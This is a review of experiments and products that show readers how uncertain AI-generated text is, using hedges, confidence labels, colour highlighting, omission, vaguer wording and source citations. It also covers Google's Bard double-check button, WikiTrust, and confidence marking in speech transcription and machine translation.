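First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects (to 77.6% and 67.9%) that could be due to chance. People without AI got 74.2% right, so first-person hedges undid most of the drop in accuracy caused by an AI that was wrong half the time.

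The table shows how often people's final answers were correct. Kim and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
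| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The improvement is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People in the first-person group also did better than the plain-wording group on wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6% against 33.0%). Most likely, a few hedges made them wary of the whole system. Their stated desire to use it also fell, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. The fixed reminder to verify, which Bo and colleagues tested on logic questions, may have worked the same way.

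Individual hedges had some effect too. People in the first-person group reported searching the web themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Marking a claim red is meant to prompt the same kind of checking. Villavicencio and colleagues later ran a very similar medical test, and none of their coloured or numerical displays improved accuracy. On this kind of question, then, a random "I'm not sure" has worked better in these tests than shading words by their probability.

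General wariness helps when half the answers are wrong, but much less with a good model. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people responded as they did in the table, adding a first-person hedge to a randomly chosen answer would lower the chance of a correct final answer from about 87% to 85%. An impersonal hedge would lower it from about 89% to 80%. Hedges would need to appear mostly on wrong answers to be useful, so, like colours, they depend on good confidence scores.

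Hedges are also less precise than colours. A hedge at the start of a biography casts doubt on all of it, and a separate hedge for each doubtful date would soon be tiresome to read. Liu and Cohan found that a model's choice between "probably" and "possibly" is a poor indicator of how sure it is, so hedges can reliably convey only about two levels of confidence.

#### How hedges work in other languages

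A hedge that works in English may not work in translation. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the opening words of an AI reply, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

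When replies opened confidently, people relied on 66% of them in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. The same people answered in both languages, so differences in how trusting people are can't fully explain this. Rathi and colleagues point out that phrases like "I think" are common in Japanese conversation, so readers may not take them as a sign of doubt.

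Models pick up these conventions. When the researchers told GPT-4o to express its certainty in every answer, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak and 80% of those in Mandarin were strong. Readers discounted the extra hedging in Japanese, so it didn't protect them. Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of relying on a confidently worded error at 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese, by multiplying how often confidently worded answers were wrong by how often people relied on confident wording. These estimates are rough, because the error rates came from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia.

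They also note that people rely even more on answers that don't mention certainty than on confidently worded ones. Readers therefore take plain text as confident, and a developer who adds hedges has to overcome that impression separately in each language.

### One score for the whole answer

A single confidence label for the whole answer keeps the text uncluttered. When an answer makes only one claim, the label is as precise as a coloured span. It could also help readers decide whether a longer answer needs checking.

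Warren and colleagues tested several versions on 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a phone chat about a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer, while others saw one that recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high.

Some people saw no indicator with the answer. Others saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or icons for sources. A final version combined the icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check.

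On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Their ratings for correct and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. So the indicator affected ratings as much as the answer's correctness did, and neither had much effect. There was no sign that the indicator mattered less when the answer was wrong, which suggests people couldn't use their own knowledge to resist a misleading indicator.

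These figures compare high confidence with low confidence. Ratings often didn't differ from those for answers with no indicator. People trusted answers with percentages slightly less than those with labels or source icons, although most people Warren and colleagues had interviewed preferred percentages. This may be because "30%" is more alarming than "low", and because the plain source icons had no low-confidence version.

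The researchers then told people whether the answer was right and asked them to rate the chatbot again. The type of indicator no longer affected trust. This is only weak evidence against indicators, because people who already know whether an answer is right don't need one. Trust now depended heavily on correctness, rising by 0.45 points on average for correct answers and falling by 1.42 for wrong ones.

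Confident wrong answers reduced trust the most, which Warren and colleagues see as a reason to prefer cautious indicators. But high-confidence answers also started with higher ratings, so part of the larger drop may only be the loss of that initial advantage.

Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence indicators had weaker effects on the medical answer, where people most want them. But the effect of confidence on perceived accuracy was small for every topic and didn't differ significantly between them.

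The main weakness of this experiment is that people couldn't open a source or ask a follow-up question, and they made no decision based on the answer. If a label would have led half of readers to search the web but barely changed their first impressions, it would have looked like a failure here. But in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, where people could check the answer, showing one percentage for the whole answer didn't improve accuracy either.

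### Leaving out doubtful claims

If software suspects that a claim is false, it seems odd to show the claim in red rather than leave it out. Programmers who tested highlighted code for Vasconcelos and colleagues asked why the AI was pointing out its own mistakes instead of hiding them. Leaving out suspect claims also protects people who never check anything. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compare omission to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that people shouldn't say what they believe to be false.

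Their experiment had 148 IBM employees play journalists preparing biographies of obscure people. Each participant read four biographies by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the claims were wrong on average. After each, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. One group saw the original text. For the others, the researchers highlighted the false parts in orange, highlighted the true parts in blue, replaced the false parts with "[..]", or made the false parts vaguer. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

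| Display | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vaguer | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Trust was significantly higher with either form of hiding than with any other display. Hiding also led to significantly more correct judgements than highlighting the false parts did, but its advantage over the original text could be due to chance. The differences in how often people opened Wikipedia could also be due to chance.

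The orange highlights were about as accurate as possible, because human annotators had decided which parts were false. A participant who treated everything in orange as false and everything else as true would have got nearly every statement right. Participants got only 66% right, so many of them must have read the highlights as something weaker than "false", or ignored them. The group had just 29 people, and its result may be unusually low, but it gives designers no reason to assume that users will understand accurate colours without an explanation.

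The task was also very well suited to hiding false claims. The statements came from the original biographies, so participants could reject a false one simply because it was missing from the edited text. Do and Geyer also checked and corrected the vague versions by hand. With real confidence scores, the software would hide some true claims and leave some false ones in place.

Deleting the 20% of claims that the *SPANUQ* probe scores as least certain would remove many true claims, since about half of those deleted would be true. Readers could check these claims and use the true ones if they were coloured red instead of deleted. Readers of the shortened answer may also trust the remaining text more, as Do and Geyer's participants did, even though about one in ten of the remaining claims would still be wrong.

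Participants didn't rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete, but they had almost never heard of the people described. Someone reading about the side effects of a medicine may not notice a gap either, and could be harmed by it. Do and Geyer suggest showing the hidden text when the reader points at the gap, which would restore much of what a coloured display offers.

### Making doubtful claims vaguer

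A person who isn't sure of a date often gives a period instead. This keeps some of the information that omission would lose, and the reader doesn't have to interpret a score. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) turns this habit into a method that controls how often the vaguer claims are wrong.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers when asked what year Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics, with 45 for 1901, 15 for 1902, 30 for 1903 and 10 for 1911. The software starts with the most common answer and adds the others in order of closeness, producing a series of growing sets. A language model then writes a claim to describe each set.

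| Answers in the set | Replies covered, out of 100 | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 45 | Curie won in 1901 |
| 1901, 1902 | 60 | Curie won in 1901 or 1902 |
| 1901, 1902, 1903 | 90 | Curie won between 1901 and 1903 |
| 1901, 1902, 1903, 1911 | 100 | Curie won in the early twentieth century |

The software adds 1902 before 1903, although fewer replies gave 1902, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together. In the paper's example, a model dates Brexit to 2020, and the method adds 2019 before 2016 even if 2016 is the more common alternative.

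The developer now needs a threshold λ for how many replies a claim must cover. If λ is 80, the software prints the third claim in the table, which is true. If λ is 60, it prints the second, which is false. To choose λ, the developer runs the method on questions with known answers and counts the errors at each threshold. A statistical test then picks out thresholds that satisfy

Pr(error rate at λ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

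With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, for instance, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 20% of the printed claims will be false. The guarantee covers the average over similar questions, not each claim, and it may fail on a new subject.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with a small Llama 3 model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that researchers chose because GPT-4 did poorly on them. They used half the questions to set the threshold and the rest to test it. Accuracy on the test questions stayed within the guaranteed range and rose as the claims became vaguer. The method also worked on real Google searches. When Jiang and colleagues simply asked the model to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

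They then trained a model to do the rewriting directly, which avoids sampling 100 answers each time. In their example, the model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level. It changed a less certain claim, that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, to "in the year 1994" at a moderate level. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is hard to prove wrong but too vague to be useful.

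Like other methods based on repeated answers, this one misses errors that the model repeats every time. Jiang and colleagues didn't test it on readers. Someone who only wants to know roughly when Curie lived may be better off with a vague claim than a date marked in red, but a reader who needs the year still has to look it up and may not realise that the vagueness was a sign of doubt.

### Showing sources

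Hedges and scores show how confident the model is in a claim, while a source lets readers check the claim themselves. Good evidence makes a check easier (a lower c in the checking rule) and more likely to catch an error (a higher d).

The problem with citations is that people respond to them without reading them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got search results for the answer as citations, and others got random links from other participants' questions.

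Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and checking meant only holding the pointer over the citation number to see the web address. This was apparently enough to remove the benefit of random citations, because when people checked them, trust was no higher than for answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73).

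Ding and colleagues found that people had less trust in answers they had checked. Checking may lower trust, or suspicious people may check more. The researchers favour the second explanation. Either way, a row of citation numbers, like green text, can mislead readers by suggesting that someone has already confirmed the claim.

#### Passages and AI explanations

Showing the evidence itself on the screen avoids the problem of unopened links. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of doing this. They had 162 people judge 15 details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong.

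One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked as the best matches for the extracted fact. The third saw a language model's explanation of why the fact was correct or incorrect. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the facts were wrong.

| Aid | Time per judgement | Facts accepted | Judgements correct | Errors caught | True facts accepted |
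|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 98% |

The three groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. People with AI explanations accepted nearly everything and missed most of the errors. They also trusted the AI that had extracted the facts much more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people with the full article), though they were no more confident in their own judgements.

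The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers told the model to justify every fact, including the false ones. Some explanations contradicted the false facts anyway, but many must have supported them. A model instructed to look for mistakes would probably do better. Still, chat products offer users explanations from the same kind of model that wrote the answer, and these can be persuasive for the same reasons.

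Irons and colleagues relate their results to research on automation, which has found that people benefit when a machine gathers information for them but become complacent when it also recommends a decision. By that reasoning, a green claim is more like the AI explanation than the paragraphs, because it gives users a verdict without the evidence. A red claim is safer because it prompts users to check it.

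When a fact was a list or a summary drawn from several parts of the article, people did best with the full text, although the advantage over three paragraphs was not quite statistically significant. They also rejected more true facts with the three paragraphs, perhaps because these didn't always contain enough to confirm the facts.

An interface can combine colour coding with links to evidence. In the storytelling assistant by Xu and colleagues, clicking a coloured quotation opened the original passage. This design may work less well for ordinary claims, because judging whether a page supports a paraphrase is much harder than checking a quotation against its source.

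#### Using confidence to choose what to check

Evidence seems to help readers more than a confidence score once they have decided to check a claim, but only the score helps them choose which claims to check. Suppose 18.6% of the claims in a 100-claim answer are wrong, as in the *SPANUQ* tests, and readers do as well with passages as they did in the study by Irons and colleagues. Reading the passages for every claim would take 55 minutes and catch about 15 errors. Reading them only for the 20 claims that the *SPANUQ* probe finds least certain would take 11 minutes and catch about 8. Readers who checked every claim would also wrongly reject about 13 true ones, compared with 1 or 2 for those who checked only the 20 least certain.

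These numbers combine experiments on different people and texts, and they depend on a search finding the right passages. But they suggest that a display should use the score to highlight a claim and put the evidence next to it. An interface that colours claims a reader can check in 33 seconds is more likely to help than one that leaves the reader to search from scratch.

#### When there is no source

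Some claims have no source to show. A search may find nothing to support or contradict a claim about a minor historical figure or a small company, whether or not the claim is true. A conclusion the model draws by combining several documents may not appear in any of them. In that case, software can link each premise to a source, but the reader has to judge the reasoning.

For obscure facts, a confidence score may be the only signal, and a low score is a good reason to leave a claim out or make it vaguer. For calculations and code, redoing the calculation or running the program gives better evidence than a web page or a score. Personal advice and predictions are harder. For example, there is no agreed answer to whether someone should change jobs, so a developer has nothing to calibrate a score against.

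## Confidence colouring in chat products, translation and speech transcription

### Google's double-check button

The best-known coloured answers in a chat product came from Google's chatbot Bard, which was renamed Gemini in February 2024. From 19 September 2023, users could press a button under an answer to have Bard search the web and highlight the statements it could evaluate. In Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself*, a journalist tried this on an answer about the band Radiohead. Many sentences turned green, but one crediting the band with nine Brit Awards turned brown because the search had found contradictory information. Radiohead had never won a Brit Award.

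Bard's colours measured support from web pages, not the model's confidence. According to Pinsky's *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (2023), Google's launch announcement, Bard would read its answer and "evaluate whether there is content across the web to substantiate it". A true fact could still get the warning colour if few web pages mentioned it, even if the model was certain of it.

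Many people described the colours as confidence anyway. The Star's *'Double check': Google's chatbot Bard can now fact-check its answers* (2023) said green would mark the parts "that Bard is very sure about". Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, part of a toolkit for designers, presents the colours as a way to "express uncertainty visually". Even Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director at Google, told Platformer that the company might have made "the first language model that admits it has made a mistake". Many users probably read the colours as the model's confidence too, since journalists and designers did.

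Uncoloured text was also hard to interpret. In the 2024 version of its help page, Google explained that an unhighlighted statement either wasn't meant as fact or came with too little information to evaluate. But orange covered statements for which the search had found nothing relevant. It isn't clear how that differs from having too little information, so a claim about an obscure chemist might have been either orange or uncoloured.

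The button didn't check code, tables or answers that used extensions, which let the chatbot read a user's email and other Google services. Answers that used extensions needed checking at least as much as the rest. When the journalist at Platformer asked for the oldest email from a friend of 20 years, Bard produced one from 2021, and the button wasn't available for that answer.

The design was otherwise sensible. A reader could click a highlighted statement to see what the search had found, so the warning and the evidence were in the same place. But the reader often still had to open the pages to check that Bard had interpreted them correctly.

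The main limitation was that people saw the colours only if they pressed a button under the answer. Krawczyk explained that checking is often unnecessary, for example when someone has asked for a poem or an email. That is a good reason not to check every answer, but Google could have checked factual ones automatically. Someone who already believes a false answer has no reason to press the button. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking, and pressing the button may have been similarly rare.

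Google said in its *Release Notes* that it launched the feature so that people would "feel more confident in the information generated with AI". This is a little odd, because a feature that exposes errors should make people less confident in the statements that are wrong. When Google extended the button to most of Bard's languages in February 2024, it gave a better reason, which was to help people evaluate answers.

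Google doesn't appear to have published any figures showing whether the feature worked. The most useful figures would be how often people pressed the button, what share of orange statements were false, what share of green ones were true, and how often people opened a link after seeing orange. Google could have collected most of these during ordinary use. Without them, the feature is evidence that a large company could offer coloured answers to the public, but not that the colours helped anyone.

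#### What happened to the colours

Google had probably removed the feature by mid-2026. In April 2025, its *Gemini Apps FAQ* still recommended the button to people worried about made-up information. On 25 May 2026, a Google help index still listed a page on double-checking responses, but by 31 May that page described only source links, as it still did on 23 October. Google would have little reason to delete the instructions for a working feature, though the help page doesn't prove that every user has lost it.

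Google gave no reason on the help page, and its release notes from September 2025 to July 2026 don't mention a removal. Judging by the timing, coloured sentences may not have fitted the redesign of Gemini's answers that Google announced on 19 May 2026, with more images and interactive elements. Google may also have found that few people used the button, or that searching for every statement cost too much. Source links within answers may have made a separate check seem redundant. These are all guesses, and the removal shouldn't count as evidence that colouring failed.

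According to Google, the remaining source links may lead to content "related to parts of Gemini's response", and some answers have no links. A related page needn't support the claim next to it. Readers now have to notice for themselves that a claim has no source, whereas the old orange highlight marked particular sentences that a search had failed to support.

Readers also get general warnings. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes the footnote under Gemini's conversations: "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." The footnote doesn't show readers which claims to check. Asking Gemini where a claim came from may not help much, because Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

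No major chat assistant seems to have replaced Google's colours with a display of the model's own confidence in each claim. The closest interfaces are research prototypes and developer tools.

### Token colours for developers, hedges for everyone else

In the days of GPT-3, developers could shade each token by its probability in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. Researchers have since built similar viewers for models that return token probabilities, though not all models do.

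Such viewers help developers find out why a prompt sometimes produces a strange answer. If another word was almost as probable at the start of a sentence, that may explain why the rest of the answer varies so much. Developers can use the colour this way even if it doesn't show whether a claim is true. A chat user would probably assume that it does, but when Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues tested token entropy as a sign of false claims, it did little better than chance.

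Developers have mostly relied on the model's wording to show ordinary users how confident it is. OpenAI and Anthropic both cover the expression of uncertainty in their published documents on how their models should behave. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty when it matters and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong answer.

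Under OpenAI's ranking, a model has reason to hedge only when it is likely to be wrong, because hedging a correct answer turns the best outcome into the second best. The ranking doesn't include how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so it can't be used to work out how sure a model should be before it answers without a hedge. That depends on the stakes, as does the threshold for checking a claim.

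Unlike colour, hedged wording stays in the text when someone copies the answer into an email, and it works in every app built on the model. Developers may prefer it for these reasons, although this is a guess. Outsiders can't easily judge how well models follow the guidance, because developers publish few calibration figures.

### WikiTrust

Colouring text by reliability is older than chatbots. WikiTrust, a project at the University of California, Santa Cruz, coloured the background of each word in Wikipedia articles, using white for trusted words and darker shades of orange for less trusted ones. *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content* (Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2008) shows it catching a prank in which someone changed the Danish prime minister's name from "Fogh" to "Fjogh" (a "fjog" is a fool). A reader who doesn't know Danish would easily miss the extra letter, but the orange background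 makes the name stand out.

The software didn't try to understand the text. It compared each version of an article with the one before and scored the words in several steps:

- A new word got a score in proportion to its author's reputation, which depended on how well the author's earlier contributions had lasted. Even the best authors couldn't give their own words full trust.
- When a later editor left a word alone, its score rose, by more if the editor had been working nearby and so had probably read it. An editor could raise a word only up to their own reputation, and couldn't keep raising it with repeated small edits.
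- When someone deleted a passage, the words on either side of the gap lost trust, so that readers could see where text had gone. If another editor restored the passage, it got its old score back, which stopped vandals from wiping out an article's record.

Adler and colleagues tested the scores on 1,000 articles, each with at least 200 revisions. Words in the lower half of the trust scale made up 3.4% of the text but 66% of the words that the next editor deleted. A low-trust word had a 33% chance of disappearing in the next revision, compared with 1.9% for words in general.

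This looks far better than the scores for language models, but WikiTrust had an easier task. It was predicting deletions, and editors often quickly delete what vandals and newcomers add. Adler and colleagues chose this test because they considered "truth" poorly defined and too much work to check by hand. The test can't detect a false statement that editors believe. Such a statement gradually turns white as successive editors leave it alone, much as an error that a language model always repeats gets a high self-agreement score.

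Luca de Alfaro, who led the project, is quoted in CITRIS's *How (Much) To Trust Wikipedia* as saying that text on a clear background "is very likely to be accurate". That may well be true of most Wikipedia text, but the experiment measured whether words lasted, not whether they were accurate. Google's double-check button later had the same problem, as people took a colour that showed one property to show another.

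eWeek's *Wikipedia Multicolor Reliability Tracker Offers Trusted Text* (August 2009) reported that Wikipedia planned to offer the colours as an option. Readers could get them through a Firefox add-on, but its server was offline by September 2017. The WikiTrust paper's evidence on readers is anecdotal, so it doesn't show whether the colours improved anyone's judgement.

Its method is also hard to copy for chatbots, because a chatbot writes each answer afresh, usually for one reader, while a Wikipedia sentence may have survived hundreds of editors. Its sparing use of colour does carry over. About 90% of the text had a trust score of at least 76%, so most of an article stayed pale. Adler and colleagues wanted this because a warning, "if over-used, loses effectiveness".

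### Doubtful words in speech transcripts

When speech recognition software mishears someone, it usually writes a real word, so its mistakes, like a chatbot's, look as plausible as the text around them. In 2008, Vertanen and Kristensson, in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, tested whether people find these mistakes more easily when low-confidence words are underlined in red.

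Sixteen people each read out 40 short paragraphs of about 20 words. The software transcribed about one word in twelve incorrectly. For half the paragraphs, it underlined words in red, with a stronger red for lower confidence, and left an underlined gap where it detected a possible missing word. The line was too pale to see when confidence was above 0.9. People clicked on each mistake they noticed, and the software, which had the correct text, fixed it at once. The experiment therefore measured only how well people found errors.

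| | Errors found without underlining | Errors found with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 81% | 84% |
| Errors with confidence of 0.9 or less (visibly underlined) | 81% | 92% |
| Errors with confidence above 0.9 (not visibly underlined) | 82% | 71% |

Overall, underlining made no clear difference to how many errors people found. People also took about as long with it (9.7 seconds per paragraph) as without it (9.0 seconds). But the overall figure combines two large, opposite effects. People found significantly more of the errors the software underlined (p = .001) and apparently fewer of those it didn't (p = .085). Vertanen and Kristensson think people trusted the underlining and stopped checking the other words.

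This is some of the most useful evidence about coloured chat answers, because the confidence scores were real. In several later experiments with language models, the researchers arranged for the red marks to fall on the errors. The figures in the table imply that the software underlined about 60% of its errors. People gained 11 percentage points on the underlined errors and lost 11 on the others, so the display would have had no net effect if it had underlined only half of them.

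If chat users responded in the same way, realistic scores would help very little. The fifth of claims that the *SPANUQ* probe rates least certain contains about 55% of the errors, so readers would find about one percentage point more errors than with plain text. With token entropy, for which that fifth contains about 34% of the errors, they would find three or four points fewer than with plain text. These estimates are much less favourable than the ones based on the car experiment, which were calculated by assuming that people would treat unmarked errors just as they do in plain text.

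Missing marks may harm chat users less, though. The people in the speech experiment had just read the correct words aloud, and they caught four in five errors without help. Someone reading a chatbot's biography of a stranger catches far fewer, so a few missing red marks can't make them much less vigilant. Colouring may also help them less, because a red date doesn't tell them the right one. The drop in detection of errors without a visible underline could still be due to chance.

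The speech experiment was more reassuring about false alarms. People clicked on correct words slightly less often with underlining (4.1 times on average, compared with 5.4 without it), although Vertanen and Kristensson had worried that they would click on everything red. People could dismiss a false alarm at a glance because they remembered what they had said. Chat users usually can't dismiss one so easily.

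An earlier speech study by Suhm and colleagues also found no benefit from marking doubtful words. Their software got about a quarter of the words wrong, and Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that people ignored the marks and read everything because there were so many marks.

Seventeen years after the underlining experiment, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) pointed to the limitations of confidence scores for flagging errors and called for more sophisticated approaches in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) used sound instead of colour, changing how a computer voice read the transcript aloud depending on the software's confidence. A chatbot could do something similar for blind users.

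### Likely errors in machine translation

Professional translators often correct a machine's draft instead of starting from nothing, and some software can highlight the words most likely to be wrong. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues tested four versions of this with professionals in *QE4PE* (2025). In the main task, 24 translators corrected Italian or Dutch drafts of the same English medical abstracts and social media posts. The drafts came from NLLB, an open translation model.

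Each version went to three translators per language. One group saw no highlights. Another saw highlights on words that at least two of three other translators had already changed, which is about as good as highlights can get. A third group's highlights came from XCOMET, a model trained on errors people had marked. The last group's came from NLLB's own uncertainty, which the researchers measured by running the model ten times with random parts switched off and calculating how much each word's probability varied.

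The table shows how much of the text each group changed and how well the highlights matched the changes made by translators who never saw them. Those changes are a fair test because the highlights couldn't have influenced them.

| Highlights | Text changed, Italian | Text changed, Dutch | Unprompted changes covered, Italian | Unprompted changes covered, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% | | |
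| Random words | | | 18% | 19% |
| Other translators' changes | 12% | 10% | 55% | 40% |
| NLLB's uncertainty | 13% | 11% | 37% | 31% |
| XCOMET | 16% | 9% | 35% | 24% |

NLLB's own uncertainty did at least as well as the specially trained model, although it also highlighted more text. This suggests that a chat company might not need expensive labelled data to produce useful scores. But even the best highlights covered only about half of the changes that translators made without prompting. Professional translators don't agree on what needs changing, and readers of a chat answer would probably also disagree about which claims are doubtful enough to matter.

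Highlights seemed to have opposite effects in the two languages. The Italian translators changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while the Dutch translators changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part. However, only three people in each language worked without highlights, so the contrast may be largely due to three Italians who happened to change little and three Dutch translators who happened to change a lot.

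No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Compared with their own speed on a later task without highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower with highlights on the medical texts, some taking up to twice as long. The same proportion were faster on the social media posts, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues think this is because translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, while an awkward phrase in a post is easy to fix. If so, colours in a chat answer may slow readers down on the subjects where they most want warnings. The delay could still be worthwhile if the checks find serious errors.

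There is some evidence that highlights help translators correct serious errors. The researchers planted 13 such errors in the drafts, such as a reversed number or a "not" that changed the meaning. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators without them. Overall quality scores barely differed between the groups, probably because a few serious errors have little effect on the average for hundreds of sentences.

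The planted errors were probably easier to highlight than real ones. Highlighting based on NLLB's uncertainty marked all 13, but NLLB hadn't produced them. A model is likely to assign a low probability to a word that someone else has inserted, whereas its own mistakes are words it assigned a high enough probability to output. Confidence scores in a chatbot have to flag errors that the chatbot made itself, which is harder.

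Most of the translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their work or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results on the planted errors suggest otherwise. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Even among those whose highlights came from other translators' changes, only one said they made the work faster and easier. Do and colleagues found nearly the reverse at IBM. Employees preferred coloured answers to plain ones, but there was no clear evidence that the colours made checking easier. A company that relied only on user ratings could therefore keep a display that doesn't help users or drop one that does.

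Professional translators are hard to help with confidence colours because they already read every word and have the original text beside them. Most chat users don't read every word and have no original to compare, so they miss more errors that colours could reveal. But a translator can check a highlighted number against the English original and correct it in seconds, which few chat users can do.
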